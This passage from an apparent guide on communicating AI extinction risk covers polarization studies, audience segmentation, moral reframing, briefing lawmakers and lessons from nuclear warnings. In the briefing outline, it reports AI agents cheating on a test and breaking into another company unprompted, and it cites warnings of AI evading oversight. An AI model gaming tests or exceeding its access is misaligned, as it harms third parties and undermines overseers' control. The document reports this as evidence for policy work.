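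Another explanation, which the legal scholar Dan Kahan defends, is that people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in their group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but a farmer who announces at church that climate activists are right may lose friends. The third explanation is that people deny that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. In a 2014 experiment by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, 55% of Republicans accepted a scientific statement about warming when it came with a free-market solution, but only 22% did when it came with government regulation.

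People already disagree more about how to respond to AI risk than about the risk itself. In a Politico poll reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that the president objects to international control, which many AI safety advocates favor.

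Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that more conservative Americans saw more risk in AI that drives cars or diagnoses disease, which suggests that conservatives aren't naturally relaxed about AI. They couldn't rule out that this was because conservatives disliked the companies, which many regarded as liberal. If so, the companies' leaders' later closeness to Trump may have helped reverse the pattern.

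### Do facts push the parties apart?

Kahan's best-known evidence comes from a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans. People with better scientific and mathematical skills were more divided over climate change than people with weaker skills, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused the dispute. Kahan concluded that skilled people use their ability to defend their group's position. But the study compared different people at one moment, and skilled people also hear more political news, so cues from their party could produce the same pattern.

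Experiments that give both parties the same information usually find that their views move in the same direction. The political scientist Alexander Coppock calls this "persuasion in parallel". Suppose a message raises concern about AI from 61% to 66% among liberals and from 44% to 49% among conservatives. The gap stays at 17 points. If only liberals see the message, the gap grows to 22 points, even though nobody has reacted against it.

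*Endorsements vs. information* reports pandemic experiments in which expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects on average and rarely polarized people. Endorsements by partisan figures often reduced willingness to get vaccinated, and one by Trump polarized it. *Participatory Research to Build Narrative Power* found that messages about health justice had similar effects across parties. But it included only 421 Republicans, so even with just two message groups it could reliably detect only differences between the parties' reactions of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

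The two lines of research are compatible if identity matters most when people can tell which side a message belongs to. No experiment seems to have tested this with messages about extinction from AI, although liberals and conservatives both responded well to Engagious' account of the Hugging Face break-in. Communicators have more reason to worry about partisan labels and one-sided audiences than about the facts.

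### Dividing the public into segments

Political party is only a rough guide to what people think. Segmentation sorts people into groups with similar attitudes, so a campaign can decide whom to address and how. The Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes how the foundation found its segments.

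Respondents first placed themselves on 15 sliders, each between two opposing statements. The researchers put the answers on a common scale:

z = (person's answer − average answer) ÷ standard deviation

They also weighted the data so that each sample matched its country's population and each country counted equally. They then used principal component analysis, which combines questions that people tend to answer alike, so that five similar questions about the economy don't count five times. The first component is the weighted sum of the 15 answers that captures the most variation between people, and each later component captures the most of what remains. Together, the first three components captured 49% of the variation.

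Next, a Gaussian mixture model treated the public as a set of overlapping clouds of points, each with its own center, size and shape. For each person, it estimated the chance of belonging to each cloud:

chance of segment k = (size of k × how well k fits the person's answers) ÷ (the same product added up over all segments)

The researchers settled on 20 segments using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. They assigned each person to the most likely segment, then picked out five segments whose members tended to be concerned about AI and to take civic action. The paper recommends two of these five.

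**Tech-Positive Urbanites**, an estimated 20.2 million people, are educated, use AI a lot and often join protests. They worry most about their own jobs and are twice as likely as average to say AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. **World Guardians**, an estimated 31.2 million, are older, more affluent and socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and worry about future generations. Of this group, 60% think AI has too little regulation.

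The broad attitudes will probably last longer than the exact groups. Someone with a 40% chance of being a World Guardian and a 35% chance of belonging to another segment counts fully as a World Guardian, and might switch after changing one answer. An average segment has about 500 people, or 100 per country, so the margin of error is about 4 points overall and 10 points within a country. Because the researchers picked segments that scored high on concern and activism, some of those scores were probably high by chance and would fall in a new survey. The data also predate the events of 2026. Rerunning the analysis on random halves of the sample would show whether the same groups reappear.

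Both groups are easy to mobilize, but recruiting mainly World Guardians also has a political drawback, because the movement will look progressive to conservatives.

### Copying the climate model

Climate Outreach, a British charity, groups people by their general values instead of their attitudes to one technology. Its Britain Talks Climate project used a survey of more than 10,000 people to sort the public into seven segments, such as Progressive Activists and Loyal Nationals. It then studied what each group cared about and whom it trusted, and published the results as a free toolkit. Campaigners can reuse the segments for other subjects because they are based on values, but the segments may miss divisions specific to AI, such as the one between people who use it at work and people who fear it will replace them.

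In 2026, a climate communications professional proposed an AI version of the climate toolkit. The project would involve surveying the existing British segments about AI, finding out whom each trusts, testing messages, and training doctors, clergy and other non-experts to deliver them. This would cost much less than a new segmentation. But wide use of the climate toolkit doesn't show that its tailored messages persuade better than a good general one. Its segments also need updating, because More in Common, the research group that created them, drew up a different set of seven in 2025.

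### Arguing from the other side's values

Moral reframing means defending the same policy with values the audience already holds. It builds on research suggesting that liberals rely mostly on fairness and care in moral judgments, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in 2013 that conservatives expressed more support for environmental protection after reading about pollution as contamination than after reading about harm to nature. In 2015 they extended this to other subjects. According to Castelo and Ward's summary of one result, conservatives supported universal health insurance more when told it would mean fewer infected and diseased people than when given an argument based on fairness.

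People seldom adapt their arguments to their audience's values unprompted. When Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives, only about 9% appealed to conservative values, and conservatives writing for liberals did no better.

In the closest test for AI, matching an argument to conservatives' values did not clearly raise their support. Castelo and Ward gave 400 Americans one of two arguments for using AI in health care. The purity argument, aimed at conservatives, promised less disease, and the fairness argument, aimed at liberals, promised more equal access. Conservatives supported the idea about equally after either one (6.76 and 6.51), but liberals supported it less after the purity argument (7.07, compared with 7.90). Only about 54 participants in this comparison were conservatives, so the researchers ran a second experiment on conservatives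 alone, adding tradition and patriotism to the purity argument. Average support was again about equal, at 6.23 after the conservative argument and 6.26 after the liberal one.

The second experiment had 188 participants, so it could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and most effects a message could plausibly have are that small. Both texts also promoted AI, and a warning might fit conservative values better. Castelo and Ward suggest that the arguments might have worked if trusted conservatives had made them. Still, the results are a reason to test a reframed message on both sides, since it may put off one side without persuading the other.

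### How much targeting adds

A campaign can send each group the message that works best for it or send everyone the message that works best overall. Suppose liberals and conservatives are equally numerous. Message A raises support by 4 points among liberals and 2 among conservatives, and message B raises it by 3 in both groups. Sending everyone the same message, whether A or B, raises support by 3 points on average. Sending A to liberals and B to conservatives raises it by (4 + 3) ÷ 2, or 3.5 points. If the campaign misjudges the politics of one person in five, the gain falls to 3.3 points.

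Ben Tappin and colleagues tested targeting in 2023, using pretests to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. When all the advertisements addressed the same policy, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, which included sending everyone the best single message. The absolute gain can still be small, since 70% of a 3-point effect is about 2 points. The advantage appeared mainly on one of two policies, and using more than one personal trait to choose the advertisement did not increase it.

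Other studies found less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' politics and demographics were no more persuasive than its best general message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that most of its AI-written messages shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear gain from customizing them. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* is more favorable, estimating that matching advertisements to personality would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, that study asked people how persuasive they found the advertisements, which is a poor guide to whether they changed their minds.

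Most campaigns would do better to spend their money on finding one message that works for members of both parties than on tailoring messages to different groups. If they do tailor messages, doing so by party alone may be enough.

### One policy in two moral framings

The following messages, written for this example, argue for the same rule. The words in bold must stay the same.

For an audience that puts fairness and care first:

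> A few companies are taking a risk that everyone else has to share. **They are trying to build AI systems more capable than any human and don't yet know how to keep them under control. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but many think human extinction is possible. Congress should require independent experts to test the most powerful systems before companies put them to use. Testing would delay some products and wouldn't catch every danger.** People who never agreed to this risk deserve protection from it.

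For an audience that puts loyalty and tradition first:

> Earlier generations handed us a free country, and we have a duty to pass it on. **They are trying to build AI systems more capable than any human, and they don't yet know how to keep such systems under control.**

The second version shows how easily a frame can break a shared passage, because "they" now seems to mean earlier generations. Changing the opening fixes it:

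> Earlier generations handed us a free country, and no AI company has the right to gamble with it. **AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and they don't yet know how to control them. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but many think human extinction is possible. Congress should require independent experts to test the most powerful systems before companies use them. Testing would delay some products and wouldn't catch every danger.** We owe it to our children to keep Americans in charge of their own future.

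The first version should then name the companies in the same way. Both versions would then describe the same danger, uncertainty, policy and costs, and differ only in the reason they give for caring. A speaker who tells conservatives that testing will help beat China, but tells liberals that it will slow the race, has changed the factual claims as well as the framing. Each audience should be able to read the other's version without feeling deceived.

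### Limiting polarization and what it costs

Communicators can start with a remedy that both sides accept. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, only 9% opposed independent safety standards. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, at most about three in ten Republicans oppose them, even if every opponent is a Republican. But a popular measure may be too weak. Someone who thinks only a long halt would prevent extinction can't honestly present testing as sufficient.

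Speakers from the audience's own party can also help. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* tested messages about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. On a scale of 0 to 10, trust was 1.03 points higher among Republicans and 1.26 points higher among Democrats when the messenger came from their own party rather than the other one. Support for the technology rose by only about 0.4 points in each party. Some Republican politicians could be messengers on AI. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, called for slower development after reading Dario Amodei's warning, and that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating existential risk. But a public endorsement reaches both parties, so a politician may lose support for the message in one party while gaining it in the other. That risk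 is smaller with experts, though they usually attract less attention.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) argues that campaigners need not avoid partisans, because a politician who adopts an already popular issue gains support without making the issue look worse. For example, many right-wing users praised Sanders's opposition to Flock surveillance cameras while insulting him. Partisans also have the largest audiences, and garrison thinks only a dramatic rise in salience will move Trump. The premise that AI matters to voters has some support. In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

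The examples are hand-picked, though, and Merkley and Stecula's research suggests that Democratic support did make climate change less credible to Republicans. Conservatives' worry about AI hasn't visibly fallen since 2023, so there is little sign of a similar backlash yet. garrison recommends funding right-wing groups as well as left-wing ones. That could keep the issue from becoming associated with one party, but donors would have to support politicians they otherwise oppose.

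## Briefing policymakers and security officials

Politicians and security officials can do far more about AI risk than most listeners, but they have little time to hear about it. García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that members of the House of Commons typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. Staff also filter what reaches the member, so a briefing's main points must still be clear when someone else summarizes them.

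Officials also need a decision they have the power to make. A member of Parliament can question a minister or amend a bill, but can't order a company to stop training a model. Taking a position also carries political risk. García Martínez points out in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that before the 2026 midterm elections, American technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million to unseat politicians they considered unfriendly to AI.

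### A warning that officials acted on

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called in the heads of the country's biggest banks to warn them about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that was very good at finding security weaknesses in software. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected banks and other institutions access, and that institutions began fixing their weaknesses, though the Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that threats to the systems banks use to send money had helped alarm Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

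This warning suited its audience unusually well because payments are part of the two institutions' job, the banks could fix the problem, and everyone already knew how to patch software. A warning about loss of control has none of these advantages.

Officials who accept one AI danger may not accept others. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA writes that Mythos helped in meetings with ministers' advisers, but only on cybersecurity, and that some advisers still asked whether it was just hype.

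### What officials know and believe

The best survey of officials is now mainly of historical interest. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The rise is too large to be chance, but it can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone, because each survey sampled different officials and much else happened that year. Across both surveys, 54% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

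Local officials may not resemble national ones, and the survey covered dangers such as surveillance and war, not loss of control. The 2026 survey of security professionals described earlier did cover mass death from AI, but nearly all of its 111 respondents already worked on AI. No recent survey of a representative group of officials seems to cover either risk.

Many officials seem to know little about AI or its risks, according to people who brief them. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first round of briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. CeSIA's head estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they met at international forums didn't know that serious people see a big problem with AI.

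### How officials respond to research

In experiments published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of policy studies, and changed their expectations after seeing the results. The researchers also told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

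That is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials, but the letters were cheap, researchers had already measured their effect, and a mayor could adopt them without anyone else's agreement. The study supports bringing officials a small, ready-made action more than it supports expecting research on AI catastrophe to change national policy.

In a 2019 study of 954 Danish politicians, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues found that the politicians interpreted data to fit their existing views, and did so more when given more data. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers paid too little attention to how precise a study's results were. A briefer should therefore choose one or two strong pieces of evidence and say plainly how certain the findings are.

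Legislators also respond to their own voters. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's representatives the results for their districts. Those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI shows parliamentarians a national poll in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release. A poll of the member's own constituency might work better.

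### A briefing from start to finish

Before the meeting, the briefer should look up the official's committees, past speeches and powers. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background, such as work on the environment or a child who works in technology, affected meetings more than party did. Briefers should pay as much attention to staff as to the lawmaker, because staff ask more questions and are more open about what they don't understand. Security officials may ask for technical details that a briefer shouldn't give (see "Checking a message for honesty and dangerous detail").

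The official should be able to repeat the briefing's main claim to a colleague that evening. "AI companies are building systems that they may not be able to control" is short enough. García Martínez recommends "AI is grown, not built", which is memorable but needs an explanation, since many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that nobody programs an AI system to deceive its users.

García Martínez opens the briefing with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories, then asks what worries the signatories. Opening with a bare assertion that AI could cause extinction would lead the listener to ask a stranger to prove it. When someone objects that company leaders are advertising, García Martínez points to the academics and employees who agree with them. The statement doesn't explain how the harm would happen, so the briefer also needs an incident or a laboratory test.

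A briefer should distinguish what has happened from what might happen, and when giving a probability, should specify the outcome, the conditions it assumes and the date it applies to. Admitting the limits of one's expertise may also help, since officials constantly meet people who sound sure of themselves.

Officials compare a proposal with the alternatives, including doing nothing, so the briefer should describe the drawbacks of each. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals, SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER, that were before the US Congress in December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Briefers should decide beforehand which details they would give up. A briefer who mainly wants independent tests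 might accept either approach, as long as the tests also cover models used only inside a company.

A parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through one explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions the next steps earlier. The briefer should request something the official can do, and the answer should be easy to check.

García Martínez writes again when nobody replies, and ends meetings by asking which colleague might be interested. Repeated contact is sensible because officials forget and change jobs. CeSIA's head goes further, arguing that a single meeting achieves almost nothing, because even ten-minute doorstep conversations designed to change voters' minds moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. That result may not apply to officials, since the voters already had opinions on the subject, while many officials are hearing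 about loss of control for the first time.

### An outline for fifteen minutes

This example is for a member of the US House of Representatives in December 2026. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, so the request concerns the next Congress.

| Minutes | Purpose | What the briefer might say |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Introduce yourself and your funding, and find out what they know | "What have you heard about companies losing control of AI?" |
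| 1–3 | Make the claim and preview the request | "AI companies are building systems that they may not be able to control. We'd like you to support independent safety tests." |
| 3–6 | Give one piece of evidence | "In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards, and it took more than a week to start shutting the tests down." |
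| 6–7 | State your confidence | "We're sure this happened. Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody can calculate it." |
| 7–9 | Compare the options | "Congress could require approval for each model, require tests with fewer rules, or leave this to the White House. Approval is the strictest and would delay some products. The next president could drop whatever the White House does." |
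| 9–13 | Answer questions | "I don't know. I'll find out and write to you tomorrow." |
| 13–15 | Make the request and agree on the next step | "Will you cosponsor a testing bill in January? Whom should we call next week?" |

A briefer should state the claim and the request within the first three minutes, in case a vote calls the legislator away. The briefer should also leave behind one page with the same content and a source for each fact.

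### ControlAI's record

Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only. More than 100 parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's statement, which mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Staff and members had warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

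García Martínez reports that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 to 50, supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. According to lgonza and a co-author, there were 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 in the UK Parliament and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They report that about 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already signed did so after a meeting, up from the one in three García Martínez reported a year earlier.

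These are campaigners' accounts of their own success. lgonza and their co-author belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. The politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the subject than those who didn't. News about AI was also getting more alarming, so some politicians might have signed without a meeting.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The margin is narrower than it looks. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 246 members of the UK Parliament in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. Counting only the UK Parliament, ControlAI won over about 70 a year if it started 16 months earlier, as lgonza assumes, but only 56 if it started in September 2024. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 members of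 the Commons in a year, almost twice as many as ControlAI did in 16 months, though it had wealthy backers and a cause the public already supported.

Signatures have not yet led to a law. In September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual members very rarely become law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a month later the government was still struggling to agree on which AI risks its own rules should address.

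One reason may be that ControlAI mostly meets politicians outside the government. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but only about one between ministers and ControlAI. The campaign has shown that politicians will publicly discuss extinction, which is useful evidence for people who have heard otherwise. ControlAI could measure how much the briefings themselves contribute by listing lawmakers it hasn't contacted, inviting a random half first, and comparing what the two halves say in public six months later. Lawmakers talk to each other, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

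### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, officials act out a crisis instead of hearing about it. Each person or team plays a government or an AI company. In every round they learn what the newest systems can do, then decide whether to speed up, regulate, spy or negotiate, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. Organizers say this lets people feel the pressure to race and discover that nobody has the authority to stop a dangerous project.

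Researchers have measured very little of this. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising. They described how races destabilized the game's world and how much depended on cooperation, but they relied on facilitators' observations, which can't show whether players changed their minds or acted differently at work. What players learn also depends on the rules. If the designers decide that rushed systems usually escape control, players will learn that rushing is dangerous, even if the designers are wrong.

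Even a realistic exercise may not change a decision. In September 1964, senior American officials played a war game called Sigma II, in which bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later. Researchers could usefully test AI exercises by randomly assigning officials to either an exercise or an ordinary briefing of the same length, then checking months later what each group had done.

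### National security and the language of a race

Security language gets attention because officials already treat security as urgent. In late 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned of AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (House of Lords Library). In January, Lord Fairfax cited the warning when he opened a debate on superintelligence, and he thanked ControlAI for help with the speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By July, more than 125 lawmakers had backed ControlAI's campaign to have superintelligence recognized as a security threat (Fortune, 2026). The security label also brings in agencies that can test models in secret, track foreign projects and control chip exports.

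However, an official who hears that AI could be as powerful as a weapon may decide to build it first. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that merely talking about an AI race could be dangerous, because countries that believe they are in one may cut corners on safety and find it harder to cooperate. CeSIA's head partly accepts the related objection that raising awareness without concrete proposals can feed a race, but thinks good proposals are now available.

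The reply is that the competition exists regardless of what anyone calls it. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Trump answering warnings about AI by saying that the United States is ahead of China. A briefer who avoids the subject leaves the official's main objection unanswered. A simple calculation shows why the objection is serious. Suppose whichever country builds a superhuman system first has a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would cause a catastrophe with harm C. If a rival builds it first and keeps control, the other country suffers harm R.

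Expected cost of racing and winning = 0.10 × C

Expected cost of slowing down alone = 0.10 × C + 0.90 × R

Expected cost if both slow down and halve the risk = 0.05 × C

On these assumptions, slowing down alone is worse than racing, however terrible the catastrophe would be, because the rival takes the same risk anyway. Making the danger sound bigger doesn't change that, but it makes an agreement more valuable. The result would be different if the country had a long lead and could use some of it for safety work, or if the rival would also slow down once it felt less pressure. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how big the lead is and whether each side could check that the other was keeping its word.

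A briefer can acknowledge the competition without encouraging a race:

> China is competing with us, and we shouldn't assume that it will stop if we do. But if either country loses control of one of these systems, both could be destroyed. We should test our own systems now, and work out how each side could verify a joint limit.

This gives a security official two jobs, testing and verification, that fit existing institutions. The message "We must stay ahead of China" would probably be more popular in some offices, but the official could act on it by removing the safety tests.

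## Sustaining public warnings: the nuclear and pandemic record

Most of the experiments described so far measured reactions within minutes or weeks, but a campaign about AI may have to last for years. Warnings that AI could cause extinction have been prominent only since 2023, too recently to show their long-term effects. Scientists have been warning the public about nuclear weapons since 1945, and health officials about pandemics for even longer. Their experience is the best available guide to how warnings fade, backfire or lose credibility.

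### The atomic scientists' campaign

After the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy and deliberately frightened people. *Fallout* (Boyer, 1998) quotes the office manager of a Chicago group advising a speaker to "scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." The chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you." A 1947 story in *Reader's Digest* described an atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

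Thousands of people responded by studying the proposals and writing to Congress and newspapers. But the American plan for international control failed, and by 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, most Americans concluded that they would be safest with more and bigger weapons than anyone else. They overwhelmingly supported President Truman's decision in January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

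Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, wrote in 1951 that it had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it. The scientists' speeches and articles had almost always ended by calling for international control, so mentioning a remedy was not enough to make people choose it.

Boyer also argues that the arms race itself was rooted in the fear that the scientists had encouraged. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence that fear failed to win international control. Hiroshima would have frightened people without the scientists' campaign, and Boyer accepts that Soviet policy and anti-Communist feeling also weakened the scientists' influence.

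A later campaign used fear more successfully. In the 1950s, scientists warned that nuclear tests were spreading strontium-90, a radioactive substance that causes cancer, and that it had turned up in mothers' milk and babies' teeth. Activists demanded an end to the tests, and Boyer says public fear played a crucial part in the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere. Scientists could measure this danger, and ending the tests was a clear way to address it. But testing continued underground, the arms race went on, and the public lost interest. In 1967 the columnist Stewart Alsop described "something like a conspiracy of silence" about nuclear war.

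AI campaigners face both dangers. Frightened voters may decide that their own country should build the most powerful AI first, as Americans did with the hydrogen bomb. A campaign that wins a law on safety testing may lose its supporters even if the law leaves most of the risk in place, so it should decide beforehand what to ask for next. The main difference is that people knew in 1945 that the bomb worked, whereas AI campaigners first have to persuade people that the catastrophe is possible. Campaigners against nuclear testing could also point to measurements of strontium 90 from fallout, and AI campaigners have nothing comparable to measure.

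### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. About 100 million people watched it, according to Overpeck's *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (2012). Groups that wanted to freeze the production of nuclear weapons organized viewing parties and trained speakers. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast. They cleared their schedules the next day to help distressed viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

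*The Day After* gave researchers a rare chance to study a mass warning. Fiske's *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed the many studies that followed. In one of the most detailed, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterward. For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran national telephone surveys on the evening of the broadcast, before and after it aired.

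| Outcome | Change after the broadcast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about nuclear war | Rose among viewers and nonviewers, then faded after several weeks | Fiske |
| Expected chance of surviving a nuclear war | Fell | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Intention to take part in antinuclear activities | Rose, especially among viewers | Schofield and Pavelchak |
| Views on arms control and defense spending | No measurable change | Fiske |
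| Support for President Reagan | Rose | Crossen and colleagues |

The studies disagree about whether the film changed people's sense of efficacy. Fiske found essentially no effect on people's belief that they could influence issues of war and peace, while Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able to help prevent a war. The two surveys in the table also have different weaknesses. The telephone survey's interviews were only one evening apart, which left little time for other news to interfere but also little time for viewers to discuss the film. The household survey allowed more time. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute the change among its nonviewers to the controversy around the film, but American missiles were arriving in West Germany that same week and may have caused some of it.

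*The Day After* probably failed to change policy views for two reasons. Support for a nuclear freeze by both superpowers was already at 77%, which left little room for a rise, and the film neither proposed a policy nor suggested that political action could work. A viewer horrified by the film could support either a freeze or the government's policy of deterrence. Secretary of State George Shultz defended that policy on ABC straight after the film, saying it showed why the United States kept nuclear weapons, which was to make sure nobody used them. Reagan made much the same argument two days later.

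Schofield and Pavelchak found that the film made nuclear war more salient and strengthened viewers' intentions to act, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites their article as evidence that the film mobilized the public. According to Fiske, however, there was no flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress. People who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information. Powell notes in a master's thesis that expectations of nuclear war had already peaked in 1982, and the film did not reverse their decline.

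The film may have mattered more to Reagan, who saw it a month early and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, because Reagan went on placing missiles in Europe and ordered faster research on missile defense. Craig's claim is hard to test because other events may also have affected Reagan. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and a NATO exercise in November had nearly convinced the Soviet military that an attack was coming. The diary shows that the film moved Reagan, but not whether it changed his policy.

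An AI film or a widely shared resignation letter may also hold people's attention for only a few weeks. A campaign therefore needs to have its request ready beforehand and a speaker who can respond to the government's interpretation the same evening. But an AI film might change more minds than *The Day After* did, because Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years by the time it aired and had settled opinions about them. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot from the film, and most of the public is inexperienced on AI.

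### Nuclear winter

Three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan told readers of *Parade*, a magazine that reached more than 10 million Americans, that even a limited nuclear war could destroy humanity as we know it. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight for months, causing crops to fail far from the fighting. Sagan and four colleagues had calculated that average temperatures could fall by 15 to 25°C. Their paper appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks after the *Parade* article, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

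Sagan (1983) wrote that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence if people are to take them seriously. But the nuclear winter calculation used a simple model of a single column of air, with no ocean to keep the land warm. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports that Sagan also tied a specific policy to the calculation, arguing that the superpowers should cut their arsenals to below 1,000 weapons. If better models showed that the threshold was wrong, the policy would look wrong too, even if there were other good reasons to disarm.

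Better models soon predicted a milder nuclear winter. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider described the likely outcome as a nuclear "autumn", though they did not dismiss the danger. Skeptoid notes that people often misread such criticism as debunking. In 1990 the five scientists behind the original study lowered their own estimates, according to a summary of Browne's *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990).

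A side prediction about oil fires did more visible damage to the forecasters' credibility. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in January 1991, Sagan said on television that the effects could resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which caused crop failures in North America and Europe. The smoke cooled the area around the Gulf, but the monsoon did not fail. The smoke was only about half as dark as researchers had expected, and rain washed it out faster. Discover (1992) asked whether anyone should listen when such forecasters warned of other disasters, such as global warming. Richard Turco, one of Sagan's coauthors, blamed television for dropping "all the contingencies" and leaving scientists with a single prediction.

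It is hard to say how much credibility the group lost because of its models. No poll seems to have tracked public trust in the five authors, and political opponents were attacking Sagan well before the Kuwait fires. In 1984, supporters of missile defense founded an institute that pressed news organizations to carry their views. The *Discover* article does show how one failed forecast can make people doubt a different warning from different scientists.

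Later research gave the original idea more support. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that models from 2007 and 2019, which included oceans and the upper atmosphere, again produced freezing summers after a large nuclear war, with effects lasting more than a decade. These researchers work on nuclear winter, and one of them was among the original five. The question is still open. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that uncertainty builds up along the whole chain of events and is especially large for how much would burn and how people would respond.

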